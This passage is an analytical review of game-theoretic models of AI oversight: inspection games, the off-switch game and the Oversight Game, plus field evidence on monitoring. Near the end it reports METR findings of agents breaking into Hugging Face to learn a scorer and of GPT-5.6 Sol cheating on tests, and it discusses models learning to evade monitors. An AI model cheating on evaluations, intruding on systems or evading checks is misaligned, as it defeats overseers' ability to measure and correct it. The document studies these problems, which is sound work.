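Agarwal and colleagues credit the result to the adaptive choice of profiles, but over the whole run the controller behaved much like one that picked profiles at random. It chose each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates for them ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. According to the settings listed for the run, the random noise it added before each choice had a standard deviation of at least 0.3, so differences this small could hardly affect what it picked. The order of its choices may still have mattered.

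This leaves two other explanations. Frequent changes in the rewards may have kept the models from settling into a bad pattern, regardless of which profile came next. Or the average of the eight profiles may have been a better set of rewards than any of the baselines. In that average, weighted by how often the controller used each profile, the solver's reward was 0.17 for an abstention and 0.02 for an uncaught error. A run that switched profiles at random and a run that held the average profile fixed would have tested these explanations, but the published comparisons include neither.

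When Elad Hazan, one of the paper's authors, presented the work in *Alignment as equilibrium design* (2026), a commenter similarly doubted that the default profile was a strong baseline. The paper's defense is that the controller's final estimate for the default was among the highest. But the controller made that estimate with models that had already trained under all the other profiles, so it is weak evidence of what the default achieves on its own.

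The same commenter proposed a more direct test of the theory. Starting from a well-performing pair of models, the experimenters could freeze the rewards and keep training. If performance fell with frozen rewards but held up with the controller still running, the controller would be stabilising a state that fixed rewards cannot maintain. Hazan replied that the baselines had the same amount of computation, but he reported no such test.

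### Transfer to other problems

Agarwal and colleagues then tested the trained models on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems not used in training. The solver from the controller run submitted wrong code on 56.75% of them, 32% less often than the fixed-binary solver (84.00%). The original model submitted wrong code on 85.25%. The controller-run solver also had the highest success rate on the problems it attempted.

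But it abstained much more often and solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-binary solver. When the experimenters blocked it from abstaining, it failed on 85% of the problems, about the same as the original model. It failed on 99% of those where it would have abstained, so abstaining lost it almost no correct answers. Its ability to judge when to abstain carried over to the new problems, but it did not get better at solving them.

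The estimated value to the principal was lower than for the original model, the fixed-binary run or the solver-only run. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the abstentions, and suggest resetting the principal's values or continuing to adapt the rewards on the new problems. Their table of values assigns 0.5 to a caught error and only 0.1 to an abstention, so a wrong program is worth more on average than an abstention if the auditor catches over 73% of errors. If the auditors caught fewer than that, replacing wrong programs with abstentions should have raised the value, and the lower score would have to come from something else, such as a weaker auditor. The fall in value may therefore reflect the scoring as much as excessive caution. The scoring is questionable because many principals would rather have a system decline than submit a bug for someone else to find.

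Even if the solver abstained perfectly, that would not show that a system would refrain from cheating. A model that cannot solve a contest problem can only guess or decline. A coding system that takes a shortcut, by contrast, could often have done the work properly, and it may also adapt its shortcuts to what the auditor overlooks. The experiment gives no direct evidence about how such a system would respond to changing rewards.

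### When running the code cannot settle the matter

The commenter on Hazan's post also objected that many training methods work well when a reliable process can check the answers, and that the harder task is to get good behaviour where no one can check. The paper's appendices address part of this problem by allowing for wrong verdicts.

Let ε be the chance that an answer turns out the opposite of what the solver aimed for, as when it means to state a truth and states a falsehood. Let κ_tp be the chance that an audit condemns a misaligned answer, and κ_fp the chance that it condemns an aligned one. The solver gains by aiming for alignment when

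p_audit × (1 − 2ε) × (κ_tp − κ_fp) × (r_A − r_M) > Ω.

In the worked example, with ε at 5%, κ_tp at 90% and κ_fp at 10%, the auditor has to audit about 28% of answers instead of 20%. If κ_tp were 60% and κ_fp 40%, even auditing every answer would not deter the solver.

Wrong verdicts can also give the auditor too much reason to audit. With the more accurate verdicts, the auditor condemns 14% of the answers it audits even when the solver always aims for alignment. If it gains 10 for each condemned answer and loses 1 for each audit, it gains 0.4 per audit on average. It therefore audits every answer, and the solver always aims for alignment. Neither can gain by changing, so the game now has an equilibrium in fixed choices, but about two thirds of the answers the auditor condemns are correct. False alarms had the opposite effect in Avenhaus's model, where they lowered the inspector's payoff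 and so discouraged inspection.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to check the auditor. A judge, such as a person or a debate between models, reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share, ρ, of the rest. Neither model can predict which unflagged answers the judge will see. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, both models can receive a penalty, so the auditor cannot rule out a penalty by leaving answers unflagged.

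Random review exposes some errors whatever the auditor does, but it may not expose enough to deter the solver. If the judge is always right, the solver in the worked example is deterred only when at least 20% of its misaligned answers reach the judge. With ρ at 5%, the auditor still has to flag about 16% of the misaligned answers.

The reviews also let the principal estimate how many errors the auditor misses. If the auditor passes 800 answers and the judge reviews a random 10% of them, each error the judge finds represents about ten, so eight errors would imply about 80 in all. With ρ at 1%, the judge would review only eight answers, and each error found would add 100 to the estimate.

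## Experiment: a model that asks and an overseer that chooses when to look

The solver in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could decline a problem but could not refer it to someone else. Many deployed agents can ask for permission. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT requests permission before it takes consequential actions, and objects that overseeing an agent is neither easy nor natural for its users. Unlike a random check, a request directs the monitor to a particular action. But it helps only if the system has a reason to ask and the monitor has a reason to examine the request.

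### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a system that is considering one action and a person who may want to stop it. The person knows the action's value to them, U. The system is designed to do what is best for the person but is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the system off, which yields 0.

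A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. The core inequality is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where the right-hand side is the best the system can do alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the system thinks that U could be positive or negative.

Suppose the system assigns a 70% chance to the action being worth 4 and a 30% chance to it being worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the person blocks the action if it would do harm.

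This advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, so the system should wait only if e is below 39%. If the system were 95% sure that the action was worth 4, the limit would fall to about 7%. A system that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the person might choose wrongly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a system whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It should wait when

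σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is the slope of that probability. C is the event that the person overrules what the system would have done alone. The left-hand side is large when the system is unsure and the person's decisions follow the action's value closely. The right-hand side is what the system would lose if the person overruled it at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool fails the condition and should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that the system's belief is normally distributed and allows any pattern of human error. The system's choice then depends on only five statistics.

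A designer can't secure deference just by making the system very unsure, because such a system also chooses its actions badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the system can learn about U another way, it may do better to disable the switch, learn about U that way, and then decide. The result also requires the system and the person to have the same goals. A coding system that gains 2 from a shortcut, whether or not the company approves, can only lose by waiting for permission.

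### Play or ask, trust or oversee

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend this situation to many steps and let the monitor decide whether to look. At each step, a pretrained model with frozen weights proposes an action. A separate layer decides whether the system plays, meaning that it acts without permission, or asks. At the same moment, the monitor decides whether to trust or oversee:

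| | Monitor trusts | Monitor oversees |
|---|---|---|
| System plays | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| System asks | Proposed action | Monitor confirms the action, replaces it or shuts the system down |

The result is a stochastic game in which only the layer and the monitor adapt. The off-switch game is the special case with one step, a monitor that always oversees, and no option to replace the action. Overman and Bayati have the players choose simultaneously because people cannot watch every decision as it happens. The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* gives another reason to limit requests: a person the AI asks too often stops giving useful answers.

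In the main version, both players receive the same reward. They lose λ for each violation, c_ask each time the system asks, and c_over each time the monitor oversees. The reward leaves out task success because the monitor may not know what the frozen model's original training rewarded, so the monitor only has to recognise unsafe actions.

Suppose the frozen model is about to commit a violation, and oversight would prevent it. With the values from one of Overman and Bayati's tests (λ = 50, c_ask = 0.1 and c_over = 0.05), the shared reward for that step is:

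| | Monitor trusts | Monitor oversees |
|---|---|---|
| System plays | −50 | −50.05 |
| System asks | −50.1 | −0.15 |

### Markov potential games

Overman and Bayati's guarantees apply when the game is a Markov potential game. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define this as a stochastic game with a single function Φ, the potential, that tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes its policy and the others do not, that player's expected discounted reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each player's value then splits into two parts:

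V_i(π) = Φ(π) + U_i(π₋ᵢ),

where π is the full set of policies and π₋ᵢ is everyone's policy except player i's. The second part can differ between players, but no player can affect its own. A game in which all players have the same reward is the simplest case, with Φ equal to the shared value.

Such a game always has an equilibrium without randomisation. No player can gain by changing policy alone when the players' policies maximise Φ. Each player can replace a mixed policy with a deterministic one that is just as good, which leaves Φ at its maximum.

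Learning is also simpler, because when each player repeatedly adjusts its own policy to raise its own value, all of them are in effect raising the same quantity. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the players get within ε of an equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves convergence for a related learning method, which was faster in the paper's experiments.

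The inspection game has no potential function, because its best responses cycle. In the worked example, the four switches in one cycle raise the payoffs of the players who make them by 2, 9, 8 and 1. A potential function would have to rise by 20 over each cycle, which is impossible because the cycle ends where it began. Rescaling the payoffs cannot fix this, because every switch would still benefit the player who makes it.

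Learning may still converge in a game without a potential. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) identify learning methods that converge in both zero-sum and fully cooperative stochastic games, even if the players do not know which kind they are playing. The inspection game is neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative, so that result does not cover it.

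### When more autonomy cannot hurt the monitor

By Theorem 1, if the system switches from asking to playing in one state while the monitor's policy stays the same, and the switch does not lower the system's value, then it does not lower the monitor's either. The theorem requires a Markov potential game and an "ask-burden" assumption about U_M, the part of the monitor's value that depends only on the system's policy. U_M must be at least as high when the system plays in that state as when it asks, so being asked can benefit the monitor only through the potential.

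The system's value and Φ change by the same amount, so if the system's value does not fall, neither does Φ. The monitor's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U_M. The assumption ensures that U_M does not fall, so the monitor's value does not fall either.

The theorem's guarantee only compares playing with asking the same monitor. In the example, if the monitor always trusts, switching from asking to playing raises both players' reward from −50.1 to −50. This is consistent with the theorem, but the violation happens whether the model asks or plays.

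When the system and monitor share a reward, the ask-burden assumption holds automatically. Overman and Bayati also prove it for some games where their rewards differ and oversight can only shut the system down, but this proof assumes that the monitor values the proposed action, including what follows from it, at least as much as the system does. That excludes cases where the system gains from something that harms the principal, which is when the principal most needs protection.

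A further result covers the case where each player's reward differs from a shared reward by up to κ per step. The switch can then lower the monitor's value by at most 4κ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, that limit is 200, which is four times the penalty for a violation in the example, so it offers little protection.

### The safe policy with the least oversight

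Theorem 2 considers only pairs of policies that never lead to a violation. Among these safe pairs, one has the lowest expected discounted cost of asking and overseeing, and neither player can do better by changing only its own policy without making the pair unsafe. When there are no violations, the shared reward is the negative of the oversight cost, so the safe pair with the lowest cost gives both players the highest reward. Safe pairs exist as long as oversight can always produce a safe outcome, if necessary by shutting the system down.

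The theorem treats safety as a rule, but a system under training responds to penalties. Overman and Bayati therefore argue that the best policy overall will be safe if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − δ) × η),

where η is the lowest probability that an unsafe policy ever commits a violation. Their proof counts every violation at its full penalty, although discounting reduces the weight of later ones, and the formula can therefore set the penalty too low.

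Suppose the frozen model proposes a violation on one step in 1,000, indefinitely, and neither player can tell which step. Unless the model always asks and the overseer always oversees, a violation will eventually get through, so η is 1. With costs of 0.1 and 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula requires a penalty above 15. But at a penalty of 50, never asking loses an average of 0.05 per step, which is less than the 0.15 lost under constant oversight. The best policy is unsafe until the penalty exceeds 150. A company using this method would need to know how rare violations are to set the penalty.

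Theorem 3 shows that the total loss on the original task is at most ε/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, if the system never shuts down and each correction loses at most ε of the value that the frozen model would have earned. At δ = 0.99, this bound is 100ε.

### Never asking is also an equilibrium

None of these theorems rules out a second, unsafe equilibrium. If the monitor always trusts, asking changes nothing and loses the system 0.1, and if the system always plays, overseeing changes nothing and loses the monitor 0.05, so "always play" and "always trust" are best responses to each other, however large the penalty for a violation. Leonardos and colleagues note that different equilibria of a potential game can have different values, so a proof that learning converges to an equilibrium does not show that the equilibrium is safe.

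The equilibrium the players reach depends on how often they ask and oversee at the start. In the example, asking raises the system's reward if the monitor oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and overseeing is worthwhile if the system asks more than 0.1% of the time. Learners that begin with frequent requests and frequent oversight should therefore end up safe. The thresholds rise when the burden of oversight is large relative to the harm. If asking lowers the system's reward by 3 and prevents an expected loss of 32, the monitor has to oversee more than 9% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. A company whose reviewers routinely approve requests without reading them could be below that level, and its system would then learn to stop asking.

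### The gridworld tests

Overman and Bayati first tested the method in small simulated grids. In one, a 15 × 15 grid of four rooms, they trained an agent to cross from room to room. They then froze its policy and marked a random 25% of the open squares as forbidden, leaving at least one safe route. The frozen policy still earned a return of about 5.17 on the original task but often entered forbidden squares.

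The system and the monitor then learned separately, by policy gradient, over 10,000 rounds of 32 episodes. When the system asked and the monitor oversaw, the simulation replaced the proposed move with a random safe one, so the monitor needed no knowledge of the route. Violations fell to zero. Requests and oversight were frequent at first and dropped after about 3,500 rounds, until they occurred mainly near forbidden squares. The system still reliably reached the goal, but by a longer route and with a return below 5.17.

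In another grid, with lava as the hazard, each player was penalized for its own actions, by 0.05 per request for the system and 0.5 per intervention for the monitor. Both still shared the penalty of 50 for a violation. The system learned to ask on about 40% of steps and the monitor to oversee on about 32%, again with no violations. The players therefore remained safe despite a modest difference in their rewards, although the theoretical limit for a difference of this size guarantees almost nothing.

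### Two language models and ambiguous requests

The larger test used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 scenarios in which an AI agent with tools receives an ambiguous request. In one, a user asks the agent to give everyone invited to a party access to a smart lock, but doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when access should end.

Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a small stochastic game with about ten states, of which two on average were risky. At a risky state, the system is sure to avoid harm only if it asks and the monitor oversees. Otherwise, there is a 70% to 95% chance of a violation, which lowers the reward by 18 to 50. Completing the task adds 30, stopping early adds less, and each request or intervention subtracts 3.

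For the smart-lock scenario, Overman and Bayati calculate an expected reward of −32 for always playing and trusting, about −18 for always asking and overseeing, and about 21 for intervening only at the two risky states. Under the penalties they set, the last figure should be between 10.5 and 12.6, because each intervention subtracts 6 and the task stops at the first risky state 30% of the time. Selective oversight is still clearly the best of the three.

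Both players were copies of Qwen3-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. Each had its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main weights stay frozen. At every step, each model read a description of the situation and answered with one word. Training ran for up to 200 rounds of 16 episodes on 114 scenarios, with 10% of actions chosen at random for exploration. The other 30 scenarios were the test set.

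Over ten runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The models learned to separate risky states from safe ones:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| System asks, risky states | About 85% | 99.4% |
| Monitor oversees, risky states | About 85% | 99.8% |
| System asks, safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Monitor oversees, safe states | 40–50% | 2.7% |

In every run, the system asked at least 97.9% of the time at risky states, but its request rate at safe states varied across runs from 0% to 19.3%.

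Overman and Bayati report no violation or completion rates for this test, and they trained no other method for comparison. The violation rate can be estimated from the table by assuming that the two models chose independently. At least one of them would then have failed to intervene at about 28% of risky states at the start and 0.8% at the end, and violations would have fallen from roughly 20–26% of risky states to less than 1%. The completion rate can't be estimated in a similar way, because oversight sometimes ends a task early and the reward combines completion with everything else.

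The system's prompt instructed it to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action could be risky, and the monitor's prompt included similar guidance, so the models did not have to work out for themselves which situations call for oversight. This probably explains much of the 85% starting rate. The largest change during training was that both models stopped intervening at safe states. This saves the monitor's time, but it is not the same as making a reckless system cautious.

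Overman and Bayati describe the environments as realistic and open-ended, but the agent made no real tool calls, and a second language model stood in for the human monitor. Oversight at a risky state always prevented the violation, no matter how many requests had come before, so the test omits the fatigue that the lay summary gives as a reason for limiting requests. Training also credited each choice only with the reward from its own step. This works when the penalty is immediate, but it would not teach a system to ask before an action whose harm appears later.

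### Which oversight problems fit

In the Oversight Game, the monitor cannot stop a system that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati designed it this way to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate the system's reasons for deferring. But this means that oversight cannot deter violations. A system that gained from them and did not share the penalty would play even if the monitor oversaw every step.

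The designer therefore has to build in the shared potential. Overman and Bayati present it as a specification for the interface, which the designer meets by setting the costs and penalties. Writing down a shared reward does not ensure that the trained system pursues it, particularly if other training has rewarded undetected shortcuts. The frozen model is also a fixed policy. If the company retrains it, the model may begin to propose violations in states where the layer has learned to play and the monitor has learned to trust.

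The off-switch game suits a single decision in which the person knows something about their own wishes that the system does not. The Oversight Game suits a long task in which harm would be accidental and the overseer has limited attention, such as the smart lock request. For a system that gains from undetected violations, the inspection game is suitable, or a control game if the developer wants to plan for the worst case.

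One coding system can present more than one of these problems, so a company might let it ask about ambiguous instructions and also check a random share of the changes it submits without asking. Suppose the company answers every request carefully, checks 21% of the changes submitted without asking, and deducts 10 from the system's payoff for each violation it finds. The expected penalty for a violation is then 2.1, which deters deliberate shortcuts that gain the system 2. It also gives the system a reason to ask when it is unsure. If asking lowers its payoff by 0.1 and an accidental violation gains it nothing, the system does best to ask whenever the chance of an accidental violation is above about 5%.

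## Field observation of inspectors and of AI systems

An observer can show a strategic response outside the laboratory only by seeing behaviour change when the monitoring policy changes and the tasks do not. A single incident cannot show this. Suppose a company discovers that its coding system deleted a failing test in a change that no reviewer was going to read. The system may have deleted the test because nobody would look, or it may do the same whenever it cannot fix a fault. The company needs the slope of the curve v(c), but an incident under one monitoring policy provides at most one point on it.

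Collecting more incidents under the same policy would not show how monitoring affects behaviour, and comparing incidents under different policies can mislead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) notes that usually nobody measures behaviour while the monitor is away, and that monitors often choose when to check for a reason, such as a suspected leak. A company that reviews more changes after a week with many violations will find that heavy checking and frequent violations occur together, even if the checks are reducing violations. Good field evidence therefore needs a measurement that does not depend on the monitor, and a monitoring policy that varies for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

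### Air quality on unmonitored days

Zou studied the control of air pollution in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of airborne particles, but roughly 600 monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day, on dates the EPA publishes before the year begins. Little else that affects pollution is likely to follow a six-day cycle, so a difference between sampled and unsampled days probably reflects the incentive to look clean when monitored. A satellite passes over daily and provides data for the days when the ground monitors are off.

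Between 2001 and 2013, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution around these sites on monitored days than on other days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and the gap disappeared when a site's monitor was retired. It exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. Local governments bear part of the penalties for exceeding the limit, and they seem to have helped produce the gap. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less.

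If pollution at ground level follows the satellite measure, the monitors understate average pollution by about 1.3% when the gap is 1.6%, and by about 6% when the gap is 7%. The error is therefore largest where a few per cent can decide whether a county complies. Daily sampling would remove the opportunity, but the EPA estimated in 1993 that it would cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day.

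The people who run monitors may also act strategically. Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether air pollution monitors tend to shut down on days when local governments have forecast bad air, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing suggests that some monitors were switched off on purpose, but does not prove it. If they were, even a random sampling schedule would not have kept the record accurate.

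### Checks on the road

Traffic enforcement has been studied for longer, but much of that research cannot separate the drivers' response from the police's. In *A comparative analysis of accident modification functions for traffic law enforcement*, Elvik notes that the available functions relating accidents to enforcement do not cover both increases and decreases in enforcement. He suggests interpreting the results with a game-theoretic model that he and Bjørnskau published in 1992.

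Bjørnskau and Elvik asked whether enforcement can permanently reduce accidents. In their model, it usually cannot, because the police relax once drivers comply, as Tsebelis had argued. The effect can last if cameras do the checking, or if the police assign patrols at random instead of to places where they expect violations. Both are forms of commitment, and Bjørnskau and Elvik considered both hard to put into practice. The studies they reviewed seemed to support the model, but the fading of enforcement's effects is weak evidence for it, because drivers may also return to old habits when they learn that a campaign has ended.

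*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that comes closer to testing checks allocated at random. It involved 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Some stations held evening checkpoints for drunk drivers at the best location in their area, on the same day of the week where possible. Others moved the checkpoints among the three best locations, on days the researchers had drawn at random in advance. Control stations held almost none; surveyors visited them on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven.

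During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% across all stations with checkpoints. (The paper's abstract attributes these figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but in the analysis they cover rotating and fixed checkpoints together.) Where checkpoints rotated, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the evidence on deaths is weaker. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

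A police chief who judged the two policies by the trend in arrests would have mistaken the decline at fixed locations for deterrence and preferred the less effective policy. At fixed locations, officers caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked, but accidents in those areas did not fall significantly, so many of the drivers had probably switched to other roads. At rotating locations, the number caught per night held steady while accidents fell.

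Unlike the fixed checkpoints, the rotating ones came on random days and covered three roads rather than one, so the experiment does not isolate the value of unpredictability. One result is also hard to explain by drivers simply moving from watched roads to unwatched ones. After the campaign, the researchers asked every station to hold one checkpoint at its second-best location. Stations with rotating checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did, but stations with fixed checkpoints, which had never checked that road before, also caught 32% fewer. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met the police on the first road expected to meet them on the second. Only about 60% of stations held this final checkpoint, and the effect at fixed stations lasted only 39 days.

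The best policy also depended on what drivers believed. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model in which drivers learn about the checks by encountering them. Given the drivers' initial beliefs, the best campaign in the model lasts 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police are checking even the roads where nobody expects checks. If drivers had known the police strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road.

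The researchers also tried to change the inspectors' incentives, as Tsebelis had recommended. At some randomly chosen stations, special teams ran the checkpoints. GPS devices tracked their vehicles, and the officers knew that good work might help them leave an unpopular posting. On nights when a surveyor was present, these teams caught between 1.1 and 1.4 more drunk drivers than regular officers, against an overall average of 1.9 per checkpoint, but accidents did not differ significantly. The comparison is hard to interpret because the teams also differed from regular officers in other ways, including their local knowledge.

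The researchers set the checkpoint schedule, so the police could not formally cut back as drunk driving declined, though stations assigned three checkpoints a week carried out a smaller share of them. The results therefore mostly show how drivers respond to a monitor that has committed to its policy. The campaigns lasted at most three months, so the results do not show whether enforcement works permanently. The effect may also be smaller in places where drivers already expect checks.

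### When more checks teach evasion

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Chile that varied the audits of vendors who sold fish illegally and sent mystery shoppers daily to see what the vendors were selling. Audits on a predictable schedule worked less well than unpredictable ones, as the pollution gap would suggest. Frequent audits also worked less well than infrequent ones, because vendors learned how to get around them. Checking more often may therefore make a violation more attractive, which never happens in the inspection game.

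The worked example can reproduce this if the chance of recognising a violation, d, falls as the system gains experience of the checks. Checking 30% of tasks deters the system as long as the monitor recognises every violation it checks. Suppose the monitor raises its rate to 50%, but the system learns enough from the extra checks that the monitor recognises only 35% of the violations it checks. The system's expected payoff from a violation is then 2 − 0.5 × 0.35 × 10 = 0.25, so it violates every time. A company that trains its coding system on reviewers' verdicts takes this risk. To detect the problem, it would need an equivalent of the mystery shoppers, such as a second group of reviewers whose findings never enter training.

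### Patrol schedules and prevented attacks

Public agencies have applied security games more directly than any other part of the theory. Kim and colleagues report that the Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service, which places armed officers on flights, have used them to plan patrols and allocate scarce staff. They put the savings to the US government at more than $100 million.

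This is evidence that large organisations can calculate and use a randomised schedule, but not that the schedules prevented any attacks. Savings don't show that either, because an agency might save money by providing the same protection with fewer officers or by providing weaker protection that nobody happened to test.

Attacks are too rare for a count of them to show whether new patrols work better. Suppose an airport would suffer one serious attack every ten years on average under its old patrols and one every twenty years under the new ones. Ten years without an attack would be unsurprising under either schedule, since the probability would be 37% under the old patrols and 61% under the new. Arrests are more common but ambiguous, as the Rajasthan checkpoints showed. An agency could send its own staff to try to get past the patrols, but they would test only the methods the agency had thought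 of.

### AI systems under evaluation

Field reports on AI systems rarely have a comparison group. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. It also reports that the agents acted on the mistaken belief that a check was in place.

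If OpenAI now added the check that the agents mistakenly believed existed, their behaviour might change little, because they had already been acting as if it were in place. A developer that knew only which checks it had actually run would start from the wrong baseline when forecasting the effect of a new one.

A second evaluation shows how such behaviour can spoil a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. It detected such behaviour more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

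| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR regards none of these estimates as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes puts the estimate far outside the range the tasks can measure. Even the lowest figure depends on METR recognising cheating, since any cheating attempt it missed would count as a success. METR based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

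A fall in detected cheating would not necessarily mean that models were cheating less. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI caught and reported it. METR adds that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Suppose reviewers find cheating in 4% of one model's runs and 1% of its successor's. If they recognise 80% of the cheating in both, the true rate has fallen from 5% to about 1.3%. But if they recognise 80% of the first model's cheating and only 20% of its successor's, the true rate is still 5%.

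The company under evaluation can also influence the monitor. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this review to be about confidential information and says the review changed no conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also knew that its report on the Hugging Face investigation might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers after serious incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but stands by its findings. The basic inspection game leaves out the payoff that arises when an inspector needs the other side's permission to inspect.

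### What a comparison would require

Neither evaluation establishes the systems' payoffs. A model may cheat because training rewarded it for passing tests by any means, or because the instructions left it unclear what was allowed. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A heavier penalty might deter cheating that training rewarded, while clearer instructions would be a better remedy for cheating that results from unclear rules. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training.

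METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and had substantial awareness of its situation. This suggests that the model could sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use. In the evaluation game, clean tests reveal little when a model can do this. But the observation does not show how often the model was right about whether it was being tested, or whether it would have behaved differently if it had believed that nobody was checking.

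To find out whether other checks would have changed the behaviour, a developer would have to run a randomised experiment, as the researchers did in Rajasthan. It could assign the same kinds of task at random to light or heavy checks, keep the prompts identical, and have independent reviewers measure violations under both. When violations are rare, this takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 2% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 3,800 independently reviewed changes under each level of checking. That is about three quarters of the monthly output of the coding system in the earlier example.

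Training also makes it harder to compare the two kinds of check. Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that the effects of checkpoints spread to neighbouring police stations, so each station could serve as a separate case. If a company trains one coding system on the verdicts from both kinds of check, both sets of verdicts change the same weights, and the company can't separate their effects. It would have to train separate copies under each policy, preferably several of each, because two training runs can differ by chance. If the company froze the weights, it could use a single copy, but it would learn only how the system responds to information about the checks that is available during a task.
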